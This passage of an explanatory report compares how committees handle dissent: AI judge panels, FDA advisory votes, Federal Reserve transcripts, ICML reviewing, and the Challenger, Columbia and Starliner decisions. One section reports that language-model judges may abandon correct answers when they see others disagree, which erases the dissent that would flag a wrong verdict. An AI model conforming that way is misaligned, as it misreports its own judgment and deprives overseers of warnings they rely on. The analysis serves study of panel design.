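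Interviews partly explain the disappointment. Juniors had hoped that the AI would get their views heard, but the seniors ignored those views. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. In the inequality for a member's vote, B > c(no) − c(yes), the channel reduced the cost of objecting, but it also reduced B, because an objection from the AI carried less weight than one from a colleague. Radiologists on the Stockholm screening panel were similarly quick to dismiss a flag that only the AI had raised. Using the channel also took effort, since juniors had to brief the AI while following the discussion and then wait for its turn to speak.

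Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time and changed little with either kind of AI. Neither choice had a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the groups should have listened to the juniors more. It also had only twelve juniors with each kind of AI. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that anonymity alone will help a reviewer on a short contract if the people who receive the objection feel free to ignore it.

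### Panels of AI judges

An organisation could replace the people on the panel with language models. Developers often use these models to grade or check text, sometimes by taking a majority vote among several. The deterrents that keep human reviewers quiet don't apply to models. A model has no job to lose and no colleagues to face after a disagreement, and answering no takes about as much computing as answering yes.

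If the models vote without seeing one another's answers, a program counts the votes and every disagreement shows up in the count, so willingness to dissent, d, is 1 by design. In other systems, each model gives an answer, reads the others' answers and reasons, and answers again, so a model can drop its objection before the final count.

*Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) used separate votes by three AI models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to look for contradictions in companies' privacy policies. One policy, for example, promised not to disclose user information to advertise third-party products but elsewhere described sharing online identifiers through advertising services. The models judged 293 pairs of statements from policies collected in 2026, and a pair counted as a contradiction if at least two models labeled it one. The whole analysis of 123 companies, including selecting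 the pairs, took about two hours and cost about $8.

The judges confirmed 33 contradictions, one of which Brackin later removed in an audit. In 16 of the 33, the Anthropic and OpenAI models outvoted the Google model, which found a contradiction in only 6.5% of pairs, compared with 13.0% for the Anthropic model and 16.4% for the OpenAI model. A person outvoted this often by the same two colleagues might stop objecting, but the Google model's 16 objections all counted equally.

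Because the same split kept recurring, the sixteen objections from one strict judge probably reflect a single difference in standards more than sixteen separate problems. The Google model's rare yes votes may be more informative, because at least one other judge agreed with 17 of the 19. This resembles the finding from the appeals courts that a dissent carries more weight when it comes from a judge who usually agrees with the majority.

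The voting rule mattered even more than the choice of judges. We can work out from the published voting rates that 12 pairs got three votes, 21 got two and 27 got one. A panel that required unanimity would have reported 12 contradictions, while one that sent every objection to a person would have passed on 60. A person could read 60 pairs of sentences in an afternoon, so a one-objection rule is much more practical here than on a panel that reviews thousands of drafts. Nobody knows which rule is most accurate, because privacy lawyers have not checked the verdicts. Brackin reviewed the confirmed contradictions and found no obvious mistakes, but already knew what the judges had decided.

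### When models discuss before they vote

Discussion gives a model that has noticed something the chance to convince the others. It also lets a wrong majority talk a model out of a correct answer. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. In 9.6% of cases, one model is right and two are wrong, and in 38.4%, two are right and one is wrong. If a lone right model wins over the others with probability g, and a lone wrong model does so with probability h, discussion improves the majority's verdict only if

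0.096 × g > 0.384 × h,

which means that g must be more than four times h. A lone dissenter on this panel is wrong four times as often as right, so discussion helps only if right dissenters are more than four times as likely as wrong ones to win the others over.

When the only correct model gives in to the other two, the verdict doesn't change, since the majority was already wrong. But the vote becomes unanimous, so readers of the result lose the only warning that it might be wrong. Without discussion, 92% of this panel's wrong verdicts would have come with a dissent. If outvoted models gave in half the time, the share would fall to 46%. Verdicts under majority rule would stay the same, but a rule that sends every divided vote to a person would catch half as many of the wrong ones.

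*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of models replayed discussions between people and showed more agreement than the people had. This could happen because the models give up their answers when others disagree, or because they hold more similar views than people do from the start.

Developers can try to counter premature agreement by assigning one model to object. In *DEBATE* (2024), a system for grading computer-written text, one model criticises the other models' arguments. The system clearly outperformed earlier methods on two standard tests. So assigned dissent can help a panel of models, though the evidence that it helps groups of people advised by AI is weak. But the system changed the whole grading procedure, so its improvement over older methods doesn't measure how often the critic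 kept a wrong majority from overriding a correct answer.

### Conformity or shared mistakes

Models can give the same wrong answer without any pressure to agree, because they learned from similar text and misread the same things. The table compares three hypothetical panels. Each panel has three models, and each model is wrong 20% of the time. In the last row, half of each model's mistakes come from a misreading that all three models share, and the rest are independent.

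| Panel | First votes divided | Final votes divided | Majority wrong | All three finally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, separate votes | 48% | 48% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Independent, outvoted model always gives way | 48% | 0% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Shared misreadings, separate votes | 26.7% | 26.7% | 13.1% | 10.1% |

The second and third panels are unanimously wrong about equally often. It is hard to tell why from the final votes alone, but the first votes make it clear. On the second panel, half of the cases start with a disagreement that then disappears. On the third, the models mostly agree from the start, so hiding their votes from one another wouldn't help. The organisation would need a judge that makes different mistakes, such as a person or a program that checks facts against a database.

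In a pilot for Brackin's study, three AI models may have shared the same misreadings. One person reviewed 71 pairs that an earlier filter had flagged and considered 45 of them genuine contradictions. The models dismissed 57 of the 71, including at least 31 that the reviewer thought genuine. They voted separately, so they couldn't have influenced one another. Brackin found that they tended to read promises too literally or to explain away practices that conflicted with them. The reviewer might have been too quick to see contradictions, though, and only a check by several experts could settle whether the models were wrong.

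High agreement doesn't show that the judges were accurate either. In the main study they were unanimous on 83.6% of pairs, but because most pairs weren't contradictions, three judges voting at random, each voting yes as often as these models did, would have been unanimous on about 68%. Seven months later, Brackin repeated the analysis with judges from three Chinese companies. Under the original procedure, contradictions appeared at 13.0% of the companies studied, compared with 12.2% before. That makes it less likely that the total depended on one company's models, but all six judges could still share mistakes, since models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

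A developer can test whether models give way under pressure by saving each model's first answer, showing it the others' answers and asking again. Some models would change their answers if simply asked twice, so a comparison group should answer again without seeing anything new. Varying what the models see also helps show why they change their answers. If a model drops a correct answer after seeing only that two others disagree, no argument can have caused the change, but the model may have treated the votes as evidence, as Tsuchiya and Baba's participants seem to have done. If it changes its answer only after it is shown the others' reasons, those reasons are more likely to have caused the change, and the developer can check whether they were good.

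Detecting shared mistakes requires cases with known answers. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both should be wrong on 4% of cases. If both are wrong on 12%, a second yes vote adds much less evidence than it appears to. Some of that overlap may come from cases that are hard for everyone, like the smudged fingerprints that many examiners misjudged. Multiple-choice questions help distinguish hard cases from shared misconceptions, because models that find a question hard should spread their guesses over the wrong options, while models with the same misconception will tend to pick the same one. A yes-or-no verdict like Brackin's doesn't allow this comparison, since there is only one wrong answer.

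## Voting order and publicity at the FDA and the Federal Reserve

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and medical devices and refers its hardest decisions to committees of outside experts. In 2007 it switched from having committee members vote one after another to having them vote simultaneously. In 1993 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings. Both bodies have verbatim records from before and after their changes, so researchers can compare how openly the experts disagreed.

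### Voting in turn

An FDA committee usually meets in public for a day. The company and FDA staff present their data, and the members ask questions, discuss, and vote yes or no, or abstain, on questions the FDA has set. The vote is advisory. Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, who studied 563 of these meetings in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, report that the agency followed 82% of majority recommendations and 97% of unanimous ones.

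Until the end of July 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud, one at a time, and many explained their votes as they cast them. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, quote the first voter at a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, who said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since then, all members have voted at the same time, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. Each member's name and vote then go into the public record, and members can give their reasons. In its guidance on voting, the FDA (2008) says it wants to avoid "order bias" and cites economic research on how early votes build momentum.

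That research shows people can copy one another without wanting to fit in. Suppose nine members each have private evidence that is right 80% of the time, yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and the first two members vote yes. The third member's own evidence points to no. She weighs their two pieces of evidence against her one, calculates that yes has an 80% chance of being correct, and votes yes. The fourth member learns nothing from her vote, so he is in the same position she was and also votes yes, as does everyone after him.

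In 4% of cases the first two members are both wrong and the whole committee follows them. Overall, the majority is wrong in 6.0% of cases when these nine members vote in turn and 2.0% when they vote at once. Voting in turn also produces unanimous votes in 68% of cases, compared with 13% when members vote at once, so the less accurate procedure looks more convincing. The example leaves out the discussion before the vote, which would give members other ways to learn what their colleagues know.

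Dissent aversion can produce the same run of votes as learning, and readers can't always tell from the transcripts which was at work. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes a 2003 vote in which all twelve members voted yes to dismissing a side effect as a safety concern. One of them had said that everyone's answer should really be no, with caveats, but he voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far", on condition that the company did follow-up studies. He may have found his colleagues' caveats persuasive, or he may not have wanted to spoil the consensus.

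Dissenting late also achieves less when members vote one at a time. At a 2001 meeting, the last voter remarked that the count was already 5 to 2 and that his vote wouldn't change the result. Once the outcome is settled, a member has less to gain from objecting, but objecting is just as awkward.

### Fewer unanimous votes after 2007

Three studies compare votes before and after the change. Their samples overlap, so they don't confirm one another independently.

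| Study | Years | Questions voted on | Unanimous when voting in turn | Unanimous when voting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urfalino and Costa | 2005–2009 | 121 | 45% | 36% |
| Newham and Midjord | 1996–2014 | 813 | 48% | 29% |
| Chan and Markou | 1999–2016 | 1,091 | 45% | 26% |

The drop in the first row could be chance, because Urfalino and Costa had only 38 votes from before the change. The larger samples are evidence that a real drop is much more likely. Chan and Markou's rate after the change rose from 26% to 32% when they controlled for the type of product, the make-up of the committee and the wording of the question.

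Committees remained largely in agreement. In Urfalino and Costa's sample, about 70% of votes in both periods were unanimous or had a majority of at least 75%. Votes with a majority that large but short of unanimity rose from 24% to 35% of all votes. Newham and Midjord likewise found that the average majority shrank only from 87% to 84%. The usual difference seems to have been one or two members who would previously have voted with the majority.

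Some of those members may have been expressing doubts that they could have attached to a yes vote under the old procedure. When the committee voted 17 to 15 in 2005 to let Vioxx back on the market, four of the yes votes came with conditions such as "only for children". Without those four, the vote would have been 13 in favour and 15 against. Members can't attach conditions when they vote by button, and abstentions rose from 0.5% of votes to 4.1% after the change. Urfalino and Costa therefore think that the end of spoken votes mattered as much as the end of voting in turn.

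### How many votes followed earlier ones

Newham and Midjord used 10,466 individual votes to estimate how often members followed their colleagues. In their model, each member has private evidence about whether yes is the right answer. Some vote on that evidence alone, and others also take account of the votes they have heard. Simultaneous votes show how much members agree when they can't follow anyone. When members vote in turn, the sequence of votes shows how much an early run of yes or no votes influences later ones.

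They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of votes cast in turn went against what the member would have chosen alone, or roughly one vote on a committee of eleven. In one of their simulations, this was enough to raise the share of unanimous votes from 28.5% to 42.6%, close to the real difference. An earlier version, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (Newham and Midjord, 2018), estimated that 46% of members weighed earlier votes and that 17% of those followed them, or about 8% of votes.

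Their model treats following as learning and has no term for the discomfort of standing out, so it can't show how much of the 9% is dissent aversion. Temporary members were more likely to follow than regular ones (55% against 38%), perhaps because they knew less about the subject or felt less secure in the group. The model estimates that patient representatives were the least likely to follow, even though they had less precise information than regular members and so had more to learn from others. This is hard to explain by learning alone, but the estimate is very uncertain. Saab argues in *Sequential Voting, Deliberation, and Conformity* that the experts wanted to conform and sometimes overrode their own information to do so, though less when the discussion had been good.

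Chan and Markou think most of the change happened before anyone voted. A member who will hear other votes first can stay passive during the discussion, but one who votes at the same time as everyone else has to find out beforehand what the others know. After 2007, the share of questions that members put to one another rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and members shared the speaking time more equally. Discussions also covered a wider range of subjects, measured by how far apart in meaning the words were. In Chan and Markou's analysis, this wider range accounts for 52.5% of the drop in unanimity, and the rest is too small to distinguish from chance.

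The two accounts are rival explanations of the same drop. Newham and Midjord assume that members' information was equally good under both procedures, so if narrower discussions made members think alike before 2007, their model may wrongly attribute some of that agreement to members following earlier votes. Chan and Markou's controls may not capture how difficult each drug was, and a difficult drug could both widen the discussion and divide the vote. All the committees changed procedure at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and the FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest.

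Chan and Markou also examined whether the committees' advice improved. Among drugs that reached the market without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety notice, 14 of the 43 recommended by committees voting in turn later received one, compared with 6 of the 68 recommended by committees voting at once. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the shorter time in which problems with newer drugs could emerge. Greater strictness does not explain it, since committees recommended 67% of new drugs before the change and 72% after. Withdrawals from the market also fell, from 6 of 70 drugs to 5 of 145, but these numbers are too small to rely on.

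Simultaneous voting doesn't stop the first speaker from influencing the discussion. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined divided votes on an FDA heart-device panel between 1997 and 2005, some cast in turn and some simultaneously. Members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority under both procedures. Early speakers may have won over most of the committee, leaving later speakers to disagree with an established view. But the study excludes unanimous votes, in which every late speaker went along. Seating also wasn't random, although Newham and Midjord found no link between voting order and members' education or status.

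### FDA votes in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has since argued over whether committees should vote at all. Robert Califf, its commissioner until January 2025, criticised "gladiator votes". The consumer group Public Citizen quoted his remark in a newsletter article defending the practice (Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA Advisory Committees* (2024)). The Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 committee members, and its *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* also recommended keeping votes and ruling out voting in turn, which the FDA's 2008 guidance only advises against. By December 2025 Public Citizen's newsletter had turned to a more basic concern, in an article subtitled "The Importance of Meeting" (Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA Advisory Committees* (2025)).

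In June 2026, an FDA committee unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the agency had declined to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In July, after a contentious meeting, another committee voted against a cell therapy for heart disease in patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). In September, a committee supported a blood test that looks for many cancers (Kelly, 2026, *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers' backing*).

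The closest of these votes was on peptides, unapproved drugs popular with wellness influencers and favoured by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In July a committee narrowly recommended easing access to several of them, although government scientists warned that nobody had shown them to be safe or effective (Associated Press, *FDA panel narrowly backs unapproved peptide drugs favored by RFK Jr*, 2026). The count for two of the peptides was 8 to 6 with one abstention, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*, so six experts opposed the secretary's position on the record. On a panel of fifteen voting in turn, Newham and Midjord's 9% would amount to one or two votes, enough to tie or reverse a result this close.

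### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. It has twelve voting members. Presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks who don't currently have a vote also attend and speak. Staff had long recorded the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the recordings were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan disclosed that the Fed had kept transcripts going back to 1976. The Fed soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay.

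Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected no outsider to see it with what they said afterwards. In *The FOMC: Preferences, Voting, and Consensus* (2005), the economist Ellen Meade used transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to compare spoken disagreement with formal dissent. Members disagreed with Greenspan's interest-rate proposal about 30% of the time in discussion but dissented in only 7.5% of votes. If the two rates cover comparable members, about a quarter of voiced disagreements became dissents. The transcripts let Meade count directly something that Fischman had to infer for the asylum judges, though they omit any disagreement that members kept to themselves.

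Meade and David Stasavage used the 1993 disclosure as a natural experiment in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals once they knew that the public would eventually read the transcripts. The Fed was already publishing formal votes, so the change mainly affected what members said in meetings.

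A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 has weaknesses. Greenspan's reputation was growing, and members may have had better reasons to agree with him over time. Disagreement could also have moved to private conversations before meetings, as Swank and colleagues predict for committees that must publish transcripts.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat dealt with part of this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018). They reasoned that publicity should affect newer members more than experienced ones, because newer members have more of their reputation left to build. If members had changed their behavior only because of the economy or a new chairman, the gap between the two groups should have stayed about the same. They used software to sort members' words into topics and measured how that gap changed after 1993.

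The effect differed between the two parts of the meeting. In the first part, where members describe the economy and can prepare their remarks, newer members covered more topics and referred to more data than before. In the second, where the committee debates interest rates, they participated less in the discussion and covered fewer topics. Hansen and colleagues call the first change discipline and the second conformity.

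Publishing transcripts can make members prepare more and object less, and both changes can come from the same wish to look competent. Future readers can tell whether a member had studied the figures, which gives members more reason to prepare. They can also see who opposed a decision that turned out well, which makes objecting riskier. In a hypothetical example, a member notices 50% of the faults in a proposal and mentions 80% of those, so she raises 40% of all faults. After publicity, she prepares better and notices 80%, but she mentions only half of them, so she still raises 40%. If she instead mentioned 60% of the faults she noticed, she would raise 48% of all faults, and if she mentioned 40%, she would raise 32%.

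To judge which effect was stronger at the Fed, Hansen and colleagues measured how often other members took up the topics a member had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the gain in preparation outweighed the loss in debate. But the study doesn't measure whether decisions about interest rates improved, and members can take up a topic without making better decisions.

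### A randomised test of the first speaker

The organisers of the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) came close to choosing at random who would speak first, which neither the FDA nor the Fed did. Ivan Stelmakh, Charvi Rastogi, Nihar Shah and colleagues report the experiment, which involved 1,544 submitted papers and 2,797 reviewers, in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2023).

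Several reviewers read each paper submitted to the conference and wrote their own reviews before discussing it. For a random half of the papers, the organisers tried to have the most favourable reviewer open the discussion, and for the other half the most critical one. If reviewers followed the first speaker, the conference should have accepted more papers in the first group. The researchers found no evidence that it did.

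The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the conference accepted about a third of the papers in each group, the margin of error on the difference in acceptance rates would be about five percentage points. Any reviewers who ignored the request to speak first would have made an effect harder to detect. Even so, the experiment rules out the large influence that people often attribute to the first speaker.

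The ICML result doesn't contradict the FDA findings, because the ICML reviewers had already committed themselves in writing and could read one another's reviews when the discussion began. The first comment gave them little new information, and they had their own opinions to defend. An FDA member voting in turn had often said nothing definite yet, and each vote she heard gave her new information. Recording views first may have protected the ICML discussions from the first comment's influence. To test that, the organisers would have needed a third group of papers whose reviewers talked before writing anything down.

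Anyone who claims that speaking order sways a committee should therefore specify what members have committed to before the first person speaks. The seating study found an effect of order among people who had not recorded a view, but it did not use random assignment. The ICML study, which did, found no effect among people who had already recorded their views.

### Secret, simultaneous and published votes

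Secret votes have the least evidence behind them in these cases because neither body tried them. The FDA says they are generally unsuitable because the public should know which expert holds which opinion. Urfalino and Costa, drawing on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, add that secrecy helps only against some kinds of pressure. A doctor who fears that a drug company will stop hiring her can vote freely if the company can't find out how she voted. A doctor who owns shares in the company gains from a yes whether or not the ballot is secret, and a secret ballot hides her conflict of interest. Secrecy also fails when a vote is unanimous, as almost half of FDA votes were before 2007, because the result shows how each member voted.

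In *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, Mattozzi and Nakaguma found, both in theory and in a laboratory experiment, that public voting leads to better decisions when members' biases are large, and secret voting does so otherwise. Public voting restrains the biases of competent members, while secret voting restrains those of less competent ones. A committee would have to know a good deal about its members to use this result.

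The evidence for simultaneous votes is much stronger. Unanimity fell in every sample, the drop in the larger samples is unlikely to be due to chance, and drugs recommended after the change received fewer late safety warnings. It is still unclear how much of this came from preventing members from following one another, from better discussion or from removing spoken conditions. The procedure also requires almost no extra resources, which matters to any committee that votes often, including one that decides on AI releases. But members still have to explain a lone no vote in front of their colleagues a few minutes later, so much of the collegiality cost remains.

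The effect of publishing votes is harder to judge than the Fed studies suggest. FDA votes were public before and after 2007, and the Fed's formal votes were public before and after 1993, so neither change shows what happens when a committee starts publishing votes. The Fed evidence covers the effect of publishing the discussion, which made newer members better prepared and less willing to argue. Published judicial dissents don't supply the missing evidence, because a judge chooses every word of a dissent, while a transcript also preserves the half-formed doubts that members might otherwise have tried out on one another.

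## Formal dissent procedures at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, both give engineers a formal right to object when they think a spacecraft or reactor is unsafe. An engineer who objects usually has to oppose her own employer, often without having been asked for her view, whereas the FDA asks its advisers to vote and they return to other jobs afterwards.

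### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The evening before, the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had advised NASA not to launch and then changed its advice. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening from the participants' testimony.

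NASA's procedures required the people who wanted to launch to show that it was safe. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and NASA managers at three higher levels then reviewed the case for flying. But Thiokol's certificate for Challenger's last flight didn't mention the O-rings. In 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall centre, had placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved the launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

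On 27 January forecasters predicted an overnight low of about 22°F (−6°C). On a conference call, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting to launch until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed the data, and recalled saying that the limit might keep NASA from launching until April. Thiokol then asked for a five-minute break to talk privately, which lasted about thirty minutes.

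Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto, which it used at first. By their own account, its engineers gave it up because they had to prove that the launch was unsafe. Someone on the call asked one of them, Roger Boisjoly, to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. A colleague told him afterwards that it had been "up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, testified that they had tried and failed to prove the motor wouldn't work.

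During the break, Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, no engineer argued for launching. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. When the conference resumed, they recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

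Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept objecting after the call, but NASA managers told him it wasn't his concern. Neither Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, nor his superior, Jesse Moore, heard about the dispute before the launch.

### Who has to prove what

When evidence is scarce, the burden of proof can decide whether a shuttle launches. Suppose losing a shuttle and its crew is as bad as 1,000 one-day delays. Waiting a day for warmer weather is then worth it if it removes a risk of more than 0.1%. An engineer who has to prove that the launch will fail might need to show a risk of 95%. If the risk is between those figures, NASA should wait, but the engineer will lose the argument.

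The evidence on the O-rings was weak both for and against launching. Soot had got past a seal on flights at 53°F and 75°F (24°C), but Boisjoly had inspected the boosters from both and thought those from the colder flight looked much worse. Mulloy pointed out that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing rules. If all those flights had been equally risky, 24 successes would still be consistent, at the 95% level, with losing up to 12% of flights, and none of them had been as cold as this one. Under NASA's usual rule, that uncertainty was a reason to wait, but reversing the burden of proof made it a reason to launch.

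The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, raised this difficulty with Boisjoly in the hearings. He noted that five of the seals held during the launch, so anyone who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong. Forty years later, Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, made the same complaint in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, saying it was impossible to prove that a launch is unsafe.

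The Presidential Commission itself found a reversed burden of proof over a different hazard, ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA it couldn't assure that the shuttle was safe to fly. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich went ahead with the launch. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous but also thought NASA seemed to be asking a contractor to prove that launching was dangerous. The ice didn't cause the accident, but the episode shows how the burden of proof affects a half-hearted objection. Saying "we can't assure you" stops a launch if every contractor has to approve it, but not if a contractor has to object outright to stop it.

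The evidence that the burden of proof was reversed in the O-ring decision comes from people who had changed their minds or failed to persuade others, and who may have wanted a respectable explanation. Hardy testified that nobody had been kept from speaking and that the discussion was much like earlier ones. Mason said NASA's comments had made little difference to him. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Dissent could have hurt Thiokol's business as it can hurt a person's career, and restoring the proper burden of proof wouldn't have removed that risk.

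### What NASA changed after Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them, and on 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven. The accident investigation board found that engineers had again had to prove that the situation was unsafe. It recommended that an authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs control technical requirements and all waivers to them.

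NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, whose funding doesn't come from the projects they check. A project manager in Mulloy's position can no longer waive a safety requirement alone. Under NASA's written procedure for dissent, a person can accept a decision, disagree but support it, or file a dissenting opinion. If they file one, the two sides set out the facts and their positions together, and a higher level of management decides. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

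It is hard to establish whether this route leads to better decisions. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review for the NRC, compared several organisations' procedures. NASA's included an option to dissent anonymously and an ombudsman to help resolve disputes, but NASA measured the system's performance only through questions in its safety culture surveys. Those surveys can show whether staff feel able to object, but not how many dangerous decisions their objections have stopped.

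### Starliner

A crewed test flight in 2024 strained the new arrangements. Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station on a mission planned to last eight to 14 days. Propulsion failures caused a temporary loss of control as the capsule approached the station. After three months of tests and argument, NASA sent Starliner home empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

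NASA had strong reasons to want Starliner to succeed, since it wanted two companies able to carry crews, and it still chose the cautious option. The agency's outside safety panel commended its handling of the mission, according to Tribou, in *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. In 1986 doubts about a spacecraft had ended in a launch, and this time they ended with the crew staying put. (The empty capsule landed safely, which doesn't show that the decision was wrong, because a risk worth avoiding will often not materialise.)

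But an investigation that NASA released in February 2026 was much more critical of the agency's conduct. NASA listed hardware failures, "leadership missteps" and "cultural breakdowns" among the causes. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency had let its wish for two providers influence engineering decisions, especially during and just after the mission. Michigan Public (2026) reports that investigators called the leadership "overly risk-tolerant", and that Isaacman blamed schedule pressure and fatigue from more than 30 launch attempts.

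People did object, and it was unpleasant. Joey Roulette, reporting for Reuters, quotes the investigators' finding that numerous interviewees described "defensive, unhealthy, contentious meetings" early in the mission. One NASA worker told the investigators, "There was yelling in meetings," according to a CNN story carried by KQ2. Another said that some of those involved didn't like each other. Dissent evidently strained relations among colleagues badly, and a formal right to dissent does little to ease that strain.

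Staff outside both Boeing and the NASA programme that managed the capsule also felt particularly excluded and worried that they might not be getting all the data, according to Scientific American. Like the outside members of a company's ethics board, an engineer who doesn't answer to the project still depends on the people she is checking for information. Boisjoly had a similar problem in 1986, having tried since the previous October to get data on how well cold O-rings sprang back. In late 2025 NASA's safety panel still counted technical authority among the areas behind the agency's biggest challenges, as NASA acknowledged when it released the panel's annual report.

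How a problem is officially classified can also determine whether anyone needs to dissent. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Isaacman criticized NASA for not classifying the flight from the start as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. That category covers losses of $2 million or more, and Isaacman put this loss at about a hundred times that. In the 1980s the booster managers didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no one wrote the reports that would have brought it to Aldrich's attention. If a rule classifies such events automatically, senior people learn of a problem without an engineer having to dissent.

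The Starliner evidence comes mostly from interviews after the event, and people who lost an argument may remember the meetings as worse than they were. Isaacman was also judging his predecessors' decisions, and he had flown twice on SpaceX's competing capsule. His criticism of NASA's leaders fits what the interviewees described. But while the shouting shows that disagreeing was unpleasant, it doesn't show how much disagreement went unspoken as a result.

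### How an NRC employee objects

The NRC has two written procedures for dissent, besides an "open door" policy that lets staff take any issue to any manager. Suppose an inspector thinks a draft report plays down a fault at a reactor. If talking to colleagues doesn't resolve it, she can file a non-concurrence, a formal record of disagreement with a draft document. On the form she explains her objection and how it could affect the NRC's mission. The manager responsible for the document must then consider the objection and explain the outcome.

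If the NRC has already adopted a position, she can file a differing professional opinion instead. The Office of Enforcement, which runs both procedures, checks that the submission is eligible. A panel, usually three people, then reviews it and makes recommendations to a senior manager, who makes the decision and explains it. The table draws on Harrison and on the NRC's own summary of the two procedures.

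| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A draft document | An established position |
| Who may file | Employees who helped write or review the draft | Any employee or contractor |
| Anonymous filing | No | Yes |
| Who answers | The manager who approves the document | An office director or regional administrator, after a panel's review |
| Next step for a dissenter who loses | A differing professional opinion | An appeal to the NRC's top staff official |

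A non-concurrence doesn't necessarily delay a decision. Under the rules Harrison reviewed, a manager with a "compelling reason" could sign the document before finishing the evaluation. Harrison recommended that managers first consult the head of the Office of Enforcement.

Staff seldom use these procedures. The NRC's chart of non-concurrences from 2007 to 2019 has a scale that stops at 25 a year, and Harrison says the agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions annually. Even if it made only 2,000, 25 objections would be one for every 80 decisions. But most disagreements may end in an ordinary conversation, which nobody counts. Harrison's interviewees largely agreed that the number of filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so it doesn't measure how well the procedures work.

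A better measure would be how often an objection changes a decision, though it is imperfect because some objections are mistaken. The interviewees agreed that the NRC would keep the procedures even if no objection ever changed anything, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. The people who filed objections cared more about whether the procedures were effective, while those who answered them were mainly concerned about the time it took. Harrison collected over 400 such concerns and compared them with the agency's tracking records. The records confirmed that answers were slow, but had no data for checking the other complaints, such as doubts about reviewers' independence.

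### Fear of retaliation

Under its differing-opinions programme, the NRC (2004) aimed to protect employees from retaliation "in any form" and promised to recognise those whose opinions had contributed significantly to the agency's work. Fourteen years later, Harrison found that some staff might still hold back because they expected negative consequences, and that others didn't trust the process to reach the right answer. Interviews suggested that staff were less likely to file a differing opinion if they saw the procedures as a negative experience, and that a main reason for this view was a belief that the procedures didn't work.

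One dissenter's bad experience can also discourage others from objecting. If ten colleagues watch an engineer spend months on an objection and get a dismissive reply, the agency may lose several future objections as well as hers. Harrison therefore argued that skilled help with conflict, for example from an ombudsman, would do more good than any other change he recommended. An ombudsman can improve how people treat a dissenter during the process, but it is less clear that one could protect her from a manager who quietly passes her over for promotion two years later.

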